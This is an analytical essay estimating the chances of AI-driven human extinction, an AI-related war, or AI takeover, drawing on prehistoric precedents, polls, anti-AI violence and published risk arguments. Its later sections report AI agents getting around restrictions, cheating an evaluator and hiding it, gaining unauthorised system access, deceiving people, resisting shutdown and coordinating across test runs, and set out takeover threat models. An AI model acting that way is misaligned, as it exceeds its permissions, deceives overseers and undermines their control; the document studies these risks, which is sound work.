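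Neanderthals are a precedent for replacement and merger happening together. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after several thousand years of contact with modern humans, and the two groups had children together. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* puts the Neanderthal share of ancestry in today's non-Africans at 2% to 3%. *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe* gives an average of about 2%, with individuals ranging from 1% to 4%.

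Recent interbreeding between Neanderthals and modern humans shows up only in the modern human genomes sampled. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, report that none of the 16 Neanderthals from the last 50,000 years with usable nuclear DNA shows a recent modern human ancestor. All 13 genomes of modern humans who lived in Eurasia more than 40,000 years ago contain Neanderthal DNA, and four of those people had a Neanderthal ancestor within the previous four to ten generations. Modern human genes had entered the Neanderthal population much earlier, in an episode that *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* dates to about 200,000 years ago.

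Researchers still disagree about why the Neanderthals disappeared. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025) calculate in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* that small, repeated arrivals of modern humans could have replaced nearly all Neanderthal genes within 10,000 to 30,000 years without any killing. This fits poorly with the 16 genomes, since steady mixing into Neanderthal groups should have left long stretches of modern human DNA in some of them, but the sample is small. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues also found no sign that the Neanderthals' genes were deteriorating over time, so genetic decline probably wasn't the main cause either.

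This precedent makes merger look less likely, because merger requires the people who join with AI to hold a substantial share of power. People with 2% Neanderthal ancestry hold power today, but that doesn't mean Neanderthals share in it. An AI civilisation that preserved a similar trace of humanity would not count as merger.

A reader of the forum version argued that people facing AI would be more like Neanderthals than like mammoths, because they would compete with AI for more of the same resources. Freitas-Groff had looked into this and thought modern humans might have caused the extinction of one of about 18 species in the human genus, or roughly 6%, but he left the figure out because the evidence was so unclear.

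The obvious precedents for coexistence are domesticated animals and the large wild animals that survived. Cattle survive, but their wild ancestor, the aurochs, is extinct. People decide where cattle live, when they breed and when they die, so an equivalent arrangement for humans would count as AI rule with most people alive. The wild survivors have also fared badly. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* reconstructed the past numbers of 139 living species from their genomes and found declines in 91% of them. It estimates that the total abundance of large animals fell by 92% to 95% over 50,000 years. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas.

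Some animals have recovered where people chose to tolerate them. Svenning and colleagues report that since the early 1960s, Europe's bison population has grown by more than 16,000% and its wolf population by more than 1,800%. These are the most hopeful cases for coexistence, but the animals cannot make people keep tolerating them, and some people are already calling for controls on recovering species.

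### Whether these cases can guide a forecast about AI

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects the method altogether. It argues that insurers can compare drivers with other drivers, but existential risk from AI has no reference class. *Multitudinous outside views* makes the related point that a forecaster must judge which events are similar before counting them.

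The choice of past cases can change the starting probability enormously. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* counts events since 1500 that killed at least a tenth of humanity within a decade, and gets a rate of 0.2% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one more by the end of 2100 is about 14%, or 250 times the highest figure in Freitas-Groff's class of known extinction threats. Mass killing lies somewhere between killing a tenth of humanity and killing everyone, so a forecaster could defend starting from either class.

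People who argue about AI call this "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps putting forward the class it prefers. Freitas-Groff admits that there are many classes to choose from. He replies that some are still more plausible than others, and that laying them all out shows what each answer depends on. In his collection, only the effect of humans on megafauna gives an extinction probability well above 50%. Anyone who thinks extinction is that likely must either rely on that one case or give reasons specific to AI. This is a good defence of using base rates as a starting point, and he doesn't claim they are more than that.

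Survivorship bias is a deeper problem for the invention calculation. Only survivors can look back over the 81 threatening inventions, so they will always find that humanity survived all of them, however dangerous they were. On the strictest version of this argument, the clean record provides no evidence about the risk, and the estimate stays at the prior's 50%.

That goes too far, because survivors can observe disasters that fall short of extinction. If threatening inventions often came close to killing everyone, some should have killed half of humanity and left the other half to record it, but none has. Freitas-Groff adds that the problem mostly affects natural risks, because nobody would be here to study them without a long history free of such catastrophes. Nuclear and biological weapons are too recent for this to matter much. The species class avoids the problem because humans can count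 the extinctions of other animals.

It is also hard to find a case in which the weaker party designed the stronger one. Mammoths had no say in what humans were like, but people will choose how to build and train an AI. Freitas-Groff accepts that this could make his species figures too high, but he leans slightly towards thinking they are too low, because a superintelligence might improve itself and leave people further behind than humans left other animals. Design is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, since about a third of the new drugs in his data had a safety problem that was found only after approval, even though their makers had designed and tested them carefully.

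States and corporations come closest to filling the gap, since people designed them and they are far more powerful than any one person. But they depend on people, who can refuse an order or resign. A superintelligence might not need anyone's cooperation, in which case the history of states would make people look safer than they are.

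## Estimate the chance of a war between people over AI

De Garis's route to war has five steps: an evenly split public, political parties formed around the question of artilects, assassination and sabotage, a Terran first strike, and billions of deaths. We now have evidence on most of these steps, although a war over AI could kill a billion people without all of them happening.

### The audience votes and the polls

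At the end of his talks, de Garis asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects even though they might wipe humanity out. He had expected about 10% to say yes, but the votes were usually near 50/50, or 60/40 one way or the other. He concluded that such an even split would make the war more bitter.

Representative polls are closer to his first guess. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults. The pollsters described superhuman AI as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all mental tasks. 64% of respondents wanted developers never to build it, or to build it only after confirming that people could control it and make it safe. Only 16% wanted development to go ahead through normal business or as fast as possible.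 De Garis tells voters in his question that the risk remains, so people who want proof of safety first should answer no. Counted this way, about 80% of the respondents who took a side were against building it and 20% were for it.

Differently worded questions also produced majorities for caution:

- Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports a second Bryson Gillette survey, of 1,000 registered voters in September 2026. In it, 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.
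- In the same month, according to the progressive outlet Common Dreams, 68% of likely voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and 25% opposed it.
- In June, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled, according to AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*.

The 82% is probably too high, because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. The bill also combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so some supporters may have wanted only the pause.

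Most of these people are not Terrans, since only 30% of the 2025 sample said "never". AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) concludes that most voters prefer safety measures to a ban or unrestricted development, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The closest match to de Garis's 50/50 is a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) in which 49.5% of respondents disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits, though that question was about AI in general.

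De Garis's audiences were probably unusual. He wrote in 2008 that the debate was largely confined to "technocrats", and people who work in AI are much more enthusiastic about it than the public. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 52% of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development, which is close to the results of his audience votes. But their favourite policy was heavy regulation, so some must have supported both.

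De Garis's war could happen even if most people take the same side. In his 2001 manuscript, he expected fear to eventually lead the majority to side with the Terrans. He thought nearly every government would then ban artilects and the remaining Cosmists would go underground. The war would require a minority willing to fight for artilects, and none of these polls asked about that. The 16% who favour building superhuman AI may just want better medicine. Neither side would easily recruit an army, because many people see merit in both positions. In the 2025 survey, 67% called solving the major scientific challenges a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% called possible human extinction a good reason not to, so at least 33% must have agreed with both.

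All these polls covered only Americans, which is a serious gap in the evidence about a world war.

### Parties and laboratories

No major American party has formed around superintelligence, and the existing parties have not divided cleanly over it. In the AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said "too fast", and few people thought either party had an advantage on AI. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had put the figures at 63% and 2%.

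Opposition among politicians and public figures also crosses party lines. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, announced the bill to ban superintelligence with a Democratic congressman, yet Common Dreams reports that 63% of Republican voters supported it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* describes a statement whose signatories range from Bannon, a conservative commentator, to Susan Rice, a former national security official. They want superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it.

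A party divide over AI regulation is still quite likely. President Trump opposes slowing AI down, and a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan won his nomination partly by campaigning on fears about data centres. In a poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 40% of Democrats but only 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. Such a divide would be ordinary politics, far less extreme than two parties wanting to exterminate each other.

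Some of the strongest warnings about AI have come from inside the industry, which de Garis expected to be a Cosmist stronghold. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from within the laboratories, called for a slowdown, and the Los Angeles Times reports that even AI company leaders now want one so that regulation can catch up. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Common Dreams quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%.

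Some of these people still work at companies that are racing to build more capable systems, so they are not simply Terrans. They resemble de Garis, who built artificial brains while warning against them. But a war needs two sides, and people in the same laboratory currently disagree about AI, while individual researchers often have conflicting views themselves.

### Assassination and sabotage

De Garis predicted that people would assassinate the heads of brain-building companies and burn down robot factories. Violence of this kind has begun on a small scale.

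On 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old Texan allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to an outside gate. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* says he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, smashed glass doors with a chair and told security he meant to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. According to Newsmax's *Attempted Murder Charge in Attack on OpenAI CEO Home* (2026), police found a document on him that discussed "our impending extinction".

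If the allegations are true, he reasoned much like de Garis's Terrans, who would kill some of the builders to save everyone. The document defended killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), a Brazilian article on a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. The suspect has pleaded not guilty. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) mentions new details about his mental health that emerged around a July court hearing.

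Four days before that attack, someone fired 13 shots at an Indianapolis city councillor's front door while the councillor and his eight-year-old son were asleep. He had supported a $500 million data centre, and the attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Exame reported in October that police had made no arrest.

Other people have attacked buildings. In November 2025 an anarchist cell carried out an arson attack on the construction site of an AI campus in Meudon, France, according to Lubrano's (2026) analysis of anti-technology extremism. In September 2026 about ten people broke windows and sprayed graffiti at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, according to police quoted in *В Монреале разгромили офисы двух ИИ-компаний и оставили призыв «Сожгите дата-центры»* (2026). One slogan read "burn the data centers".

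These incidents confirm part of de Garis's forecast, but they are weak evidence that a war is approaching. Exame reports that CSIS classes both April attacks as terrorism but found no link between the attackers and no organisation behind them. Nobody died in either attack. Of these incidents, only the attack on Altman's home clearly involved a fear of extinction. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) found that explicit, credible threats make up only a fraction of the opposition to data centres, and that much of this opposition concerns electricity, water and local economies.

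De Garis also expected Terran hate groups to organise the sabotage. So far, the organisations closest to the Terran position have condemned it. The Future of Life Institute condemned the attack on Altman's home the day it happened. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, said the suspect had no role in the group. He had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence.

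Somebody will probably kill an AI executive or researcher over AI before 2100, since there has already been one apparent attempt and 74 years remain. But many political movements have had a violent fringe without causing a war. The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand led to the First World War because the great powers already had alliances, mass armies and plans to use them. Nobody opposed to superintelligence has anything comparable.

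### The first strike, the Cyborgs and the time available

The Terrans would need an army for their first strike. In de Garis's 2008 paper, they get one by seizing a world government in a coup, but there is little sign of such a government today.

His manuscript describes a more believable route than the coup, because the people who want to strike already control a state. Machines cause a series of accidents, the public demands a ban, and most countries agree, but a few refuse because their economies depend on the industry. De Garis imagines embargoes against these countries and Cosmist scientists moving to them. He also considers a separate Cosmist state with its own nuclear weapons, but remarks that Terran nations could easily destroy it in a first strike. He would prefer the Cosmists to build a secret colony in space. He calls all of this speculation.

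In both versions, Cyborgs bring the war closer. Terrans already count them as artilects, so they see each new Cyborg as a sign that it will soon be too late to attack. De Garis adds that Terrans would become more paranoid because they could not easily tell Cyborgs from other people. The implants might be only a few cubic millimetres, so Terrans would need brain scans to find them. He imagines Terrans scanning people who want to leave the earth, and possibly killing any Cyborgs on the spot.

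This is a reasonable account of how fear might spread, since people who can't identify their enemy may accuse anyone. But it works only if powerful implants arrive before artilects. If superintelligence comes first, there will be few Cyborgs to fear before it arrives, and afterwards it will be too late for the Terrans to prevent it.

De Garis's sequence also takes a long time, because people have to buy several generations of household robots, become alarmed, organise, pass bans and arm themselves. He allowed decades for this because he thought engineers would have to work out the brain piece by piece. AI companies have instead made rapid progress by training large systems on data, without first working out how the brain works. The attack on Altman's home came before any Terran party existed and before clever household robots were common, so events are already happening in a different order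 from the one he described.

De Garis saw this weakness. If a machine learned to improve its own design early, he wrote, it could escape human control in seconds and make the artilect debate irrelevant. He doubted this would happen within about fifty years, but admitted he might be wrong. If Coxon's colleagues are right to fear superhuman systems by the end of the decade, there is almost no time for the sequence de Garis described. However, a government with a few thousand missiles needs much less time to start a war than a political movement does.

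### War between states

The best modern argument that AI could lead to war concerns rival states rather than Terrans and Cosmists. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence. They would have a strong reason to do so, because a state that got there first might dominate all the others, and a state that lost control of its system might endanger everyone.

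A state's rivals could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil the training of a new AI system. If that failed, they could bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think it could keep the peace, because no state would make an open bid for superintelligence if it expected its rivals to wreck the project. To make the standoff more stable, they recommend that states tell each other which actions would provoke which responses, and build data centres away from cities.

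This has the same logic as the Terran first strike, but it is much more plausible because it needs no mass movement, new ideology or world government. The United States and China are already rivals and already have the weapons.

The obvious weakness of this scheme is that rivals can't reliably tell how close a project is to superintelligence, as the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). They can count chips and data centres, but those counts may not reveal a better algorithm. A state might therefore wait too long, or attack over a false alarm. Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, have also questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under this scheme a state must attack first, in peacetime, without knowing whether the project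 has copies elsewhere.

Nuclear programmes offer some precedents. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three countries had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969, but neither did. States have therefore been much more willing to attack weak rivals than strong ones. An American or Chinese attack on the other's data centres would be far more dangerous than any of these bombings.

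The two governments also have other ways to deal with the problem. They agreed on an AI dialogue in September 2026. Talks like this can reduce the risk of a false alarm, but they don't remove the incentive to get ahead. It is also too early to say that this dialogue has achieved much.

### The death-toll graph

De Garis bases his prediction that such a war would cause "gigadeath" on a graph of deaths in major wars. He gives 1 million for the Napoleonic wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second, and extends the curve to billions in the late 21st century.

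The simplest curve of this kind is an exponential, which multiplies by the same factor every year. From 1 million deaths in 1815 to 75 million in 1945, the annual growth rate is ln(75) / 130, or about 3.3%, so the death toll doubles every 21 years. The formula for a war in year *t* is:

deaths = 75 million × e^(0.0332 × (t − 1945))

The extrapolation gives about 470 million deaths for a war in 2000 and 9 billion for one in 2090. The result depends heavily on the starting figures. For example, de Garis's figure of 1 million deaths in the Napoleonic wars is low, since historians often give several million.

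| Napoleonic wars | Second World War | Predicted for 2000 | Predicted for 2090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50 million | 260 million | 3.9 billion |
| 1 million | 75 million | 470 million | 9 billion |
| 1 million | 100 million | 700 million | 17 billion |
| 5 million | 75 million | 240 million | 1.5 billion |

The third row predicts more deaths than the roughly 10 billion people the United Nations expects to be alive late this century. Every row is also wrong about the period since 1945. The highest well-known figure for the deadliest war around 2000, in the Congo, is 5.4 million deaths, about a hundredth of what the middle estimate predicts. No other war since 1945 has come near the curve either. De Garis drew the trend through three wars that happened to increase in size, and left out the Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed perhaps 20 million people or more by 1864, when the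 curve predicts about 5 million.

Statisticians who study many more wars don't find a steady rise in their severity. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Small wars are common and huge ones are rare, though far less rare than a bell curve would predict, so a long quiet period proves little. Clauset calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be good evidence of a lasting change.

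Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb reached a similar conclusion in 2016 using two thousand years of records. They estimated that the true average severity of war is at least three times the recorded average, because the worst wars are so rare that too few appear in the record. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller found no sign that wars have become less likely to escalate. All this work counts against de Garis's curve and against the view that the world has outgrown enormous wars.

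Modern weapons could kill a billion people. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in the journal *Nature Food*, modelled how soot from burning cities would cool the climate and cause harvests to fail. They estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would kill about 360 million people directly and more than 5 billion through famine. A war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion, again mostly through famine. Other modellers, including a group at Los Alamos National Laboratory, think much less soot would rise high enough to cool the climate. If they are right, even a very large nuclear war might kill fewer than a billion people.

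### A probability for the war

Clauset's model gives a median wait of about 1,300 years for a war with a billion battle deaths, so the starting probability is about 0.05% a year, or 4% by the end of 2100. But he counted only battle deaths, and the threshold for a war over AI includes civilians. If soldiers are a quarter of the dead, the threshold falls to 250 million battle deaths and the probability rises to about 8%. These figures are shaky because no war in his data was anywhere near this large.

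They also cover wars fought for any reason. Suppose a quarter of such wars this century would be over who builds or controls AI. This is a guess, and a high one by historical standards, but AI may well become the most valuable thing great powers compete for. The probability of a billion-death war over AI is then 1% to 2%.

A forecaster can check this by estimating the steps in a conflict between states. The percentages here are illustrative judgements, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

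| Step, by 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| A nuclear power sees a rival's bid for superintelligence as intolerable | 50% |
| It attacks the project physically, as well as by hacking | 20% |
| The attack leads to a war between nuclear powers | 25% |
| The war kills at least a billion people | 40% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives 1%. That is probably a little low for the chance of a war over AI, because it leaves out other routes, such as an invasion to seize chip factories or a war to enforce a worldwide ban.

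A fair estimate is about 2%, though anything from 0.5% to 5% is defensible. Most of that chance comes from war between states. The chance of the war de Garis predicted is probably well below 0.1%, although he thought it almost certain.

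## Estimate the chance that AI takes power from people

The Terrans in de Garis's forecast would go to war to prevent an AI takeover. A takeover can count as either of two outcomes on the six-outcome list, mass killing or AI rule with most people alive, so its probability has to cover both.

Past cases gave a starting figure of roughly 10%. To improve on it, a forecaster needs reasons specific to AI. The usual argument for expecting a takeover has five premises:

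1. Somebody builds superintelligence.
2. It pursues goals of its own.
3. Those goals conflict with what people want.
4. Power serves almost any goal, so the AI tries to gain it.
5. People fail to stop it.

The fourth premise explains why an AI with a harmless-sounding goal could be dangerous. Whether the goal is to cure a disease or make paperclips, more money and computers will help, and being switched off will stop the AI from achieving it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contrasts a power-seeking AI with a nuclear accident, which leaves contamination that is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A power-seeking AI would work against the people trying to contain it.

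### Carlsmith's calculation

Joe Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, splits the argument into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened. The first step requires less than superintelligence. The AI must beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. It must also make plans and understand how power would help it carry them out.

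| Step, by 2070 | Probability (2021) | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will, but that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some AI in use seeks power and does more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
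| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Whether a takeover would count as one, the last step in the table, is a judgement about how bad the result would be, so the figure for the takeover itself is the 5.4% in the row above.

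In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, though he did not change the figures for the individual steps. He had never put much trust in these numbers. When he tried low and high guesses for every step, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also worried that most of the people he discussed the risk with were already alarmed about it.

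Carlsmith knew that multiplying many stages can give too low a total, so he also tried a version with three steps, which again gave about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%). This is weak confirmation of the first estimate, because he chose the new numbers to agree with the old ones. He would also have added a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't follow his steps.

His first two steps need updating. AI companies now sell agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, so there is not much doubt that people have reasons to build AI that plans. If both steps rise to 95% and the others stay the same, the chance of a takeover becomes:

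0.95 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 = 9.4%

Moving the deadline from 2070 to 2100 would raise this a little more.

### The case for near-certainty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of MIRI, think such figures are far too low. In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025), they argue that if people build superintelligence with anything like present methods, conflict with it is close to inevitable, and people would lose as easily as the best human chess players now lose to computers. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes losing control as the "default outcome" in their view.

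Their main reason is that training shapes what an AI does but doesn't let anyone choose what it wants. Yudkowsky compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet hardly any men donate to sperm banks as often as they can. People can know what evolution selected for and still want something else, and an AI could likewise understand what its developers want without wanting it. If it were far more capable than people, the developers would get no second attempt after the first serious failure.

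Near-certainty that AI will take power requires even greater certainty about each step in the argument. Five steps at 95% each multiply to only 77%, and reaching 95% overall requires about 99% for each. Yudkowsky and Soares reasonably answer that the steps are not really separate, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would almost automatically see that power is useful and succeed in taking it. But the conclusion then depends almost entirely on the premise about conflicting goals, and the comparison with evolution is too weak to make that premise nearly certain. Evolution had no foresight and no process for checking what its creatures wanted, whereas developers can test a system, change its training and try again, at least while it is too weak to resist.

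The recent misbehaviour of AI agents also can't be the original basis for Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that Yudkowsky announced a strategy of "death with dignity" for MIRI in April 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, because he thought humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem. He and Soares don't think a takeover is inevitable, since people could refuse to build superintelligence. MIRI's online supplement to their book includes a draft treaty.

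### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity by outnumbering it. Some risk would therefore remain even if superintelligence turned out to be impossible or centuries away.

Training a large AI system takes far more computing power than running it, and his argument relies on this difference. He supposes that around 2036 somebody trains the first AI that can do any job a person could do remotely from a computer. He estimates that the same computing power could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more cheaply, so their numbers would keep growing.

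People could switch off the servers, but Karnofsky doubts they would do it in time. He expects the AIs to behave well while businesses and armies come to depend on them, and to win over people who could give them property and hardware of their own.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only a godlike machine could be dangerous. But Karnofsky assumes that AIs would want to defeat humanity and that they would all cooperate, and he leaves the reasons for other essays. His argument supports the fifth premise and makes the first less important, but a forecaster still needs evidence for the second, third and fourth.

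### Whether AI will stay a tool

A route planner works out a route and stops. If advanced AI worked the same way, nobody would need to worry about its goals. Carlsmith gave a 20% chance that the second step of his argument is false, mostly because collections of specialised programs might do the work that seems to require an agent.

This has been a poor forecast of the industry. Customers want systems that finish whole jobs, and companies supply them. In 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into systems at two companies. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a United Nations brief from September by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

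However, people had given those agents their task. The agents chose how to carry it out, and the task ended when the test did. This is very different from an AI having lasting aims that nobody gave it, so the evidence only partly supports the second premise.

### Whether training can instil adequate values

In Carlsmith's account, an AI system can be safe enough without perfect values, as long as it doesn't seek power in any situation it actually encounters. He thought that training hard against visible misbehaviour might do much to achieve this. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to avoid selling products that act against their customers. For these reasons, he put his third step at only 40%.

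Training can fail in two well-known ways. In specification gaming, an AI satisfies the literal goal but not the intended one. For example, OpenAI once rewarded an agent for hitting targets in a boat-racing game, and the agent circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. In goal misgeneralisation, an AI learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it afterwards. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) found strong evidence for specification gaming, mostly from toy settings, and sparse evidence for goal misgeneralisation. She found no public example of misaligned AI seeking power.

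The evidence for unintended goals is much stronger now than when her review came out in 2023. The UN panel reports that between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around restrictions, cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests.

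The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, had similar trouble. ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see* reports that in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent deceived someone without being told to. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents based on models from both Anthropic and OpenAI were involved, so one company's mistakes can't explain all of the incidents.

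The testers had switched off some safeguards, so 10 in 122 is a poor guide to how often ordinary products misbehave, but they do misbehave. ITWeb also describes a study in which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts and found 698 incidents in which AI acted against its user's intentions or concealed what it had done. People are more likely to share a strange conversation than a dull one, so this isn't a reliable rate either. When one man in Melbourne asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class, it had already done so by cancelling a stranger's booking.

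Some experts blame incompetence rather than conflicting goals. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg, a security executive, says that an agent is trying to complete its task and doesn't reliably grasp limits that an employee would take for granted. That explains the gym booking well but OpenAI's agents less well, because an agent that hides its cheating has probably recognized that somebody would object. Anthropic itself blamed weak security, motivated reasoning by the models, and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

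### Why the incidents say little about a wish to rule

The agents behaved like a student who breaks into an office to see the exam paper, which shows that he will cheat for a good mark, not that he wants to run the university. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the actions were "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". None of these accounts describes an agent that set out to govern or kill anyone.

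The takeover argument requires only that power be useful for whatever the AI is trying to do, though, not that the AI want to rule. In a small way, power was useful to the agents, which took access that nobody had given them because it helped with the task. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the same newspaper that OpenAI had lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported that scientists advising the UN had also found that some AI systems resisted attempts to shut them down. Staying switched on is the simplest kind of power, but a system might resist shutdown just because it is halfway through a job.

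So the fourth premise has gained some support, mostly for short tasks. An AI that cares only about finishing today's work gains little from controlling the world next year, and Carlsmith counted limited time horizons among the reasons the damage might stay small. But companies want AI that can run projects for months or years, and a longer project gives an AI more reason to collect resources and avoid interruption. Nobody yet knows whether training an AI for long projects gives it goals that continue after those projects end.

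Anthropic's risk ratings are consistent with this reading. On 1 September 2026, the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing uncertainty after the recent incidents. It kept the "low" rating three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. In November, the blogger thezvi, who often criticises the company's safety judgements, tentatively agreed with the same rating for a newer model in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

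The "low" rating in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) applies to today's models and is not a forecast for the century. It is also the company's rating of its own products. The argument for it relies partly on the claim that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, which will no longer hold if they get better at it. Anthropic lists this as a caveat, along with the possibility that abilities change suddenly as models grow.

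### Whether people could stop it

If many companies and governments have powerful AI, the systems might keep one another in check, much as rival states do. A single rogue AI would then face others that are at least as capable and still work for people. Karnofsky thinks these checks fail if the AIs have more in common with one another than with us, because the outcome then depends on the strength of all AIs against that of all humans. Carlsmith adds that copies of one system may coordinate far better than human groups can.

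The 2026 evidence slightly favours the pessimists. OpenAI's agents communicated across test runs that were supposed to be separate. But the agents all came from one company and were doing similar tasks. It would be much more worrying if AIs from rival companies, with different training and different jobs, joined forces against both companies, and that didn't happen in any of these incidents.

Warning signs are a better reason for hope. Carlsmith expected AI failures to start small and become more serious, which would give people time to recall products, pass laws and sign agreements. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors, and societies have held back from human cloning. If AI improves gradually, similar responses may be enough to stop it from taking power.

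AI companies have already responded to some of the warnings. After an agent got around a network restriction on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from IT之家. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI then gave four outside organisations access to its internal systems, in the same week that California sued the company over 80 incidents that the state says showed a "loss of control". In late November, Anthropic postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a precaution and said no incident had prompted it.

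These delays were a real sacrifice for companies under competitive pressure, but they were short. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes OpenAI's arrangement but points out that evaluators got less access than employees, although the company's chief executive had promised them the same. Carlsmith foresaw that if caution makes a system slower or more expensive, careful developers will fall behind careless ones unless everyone agrees to slow down together.

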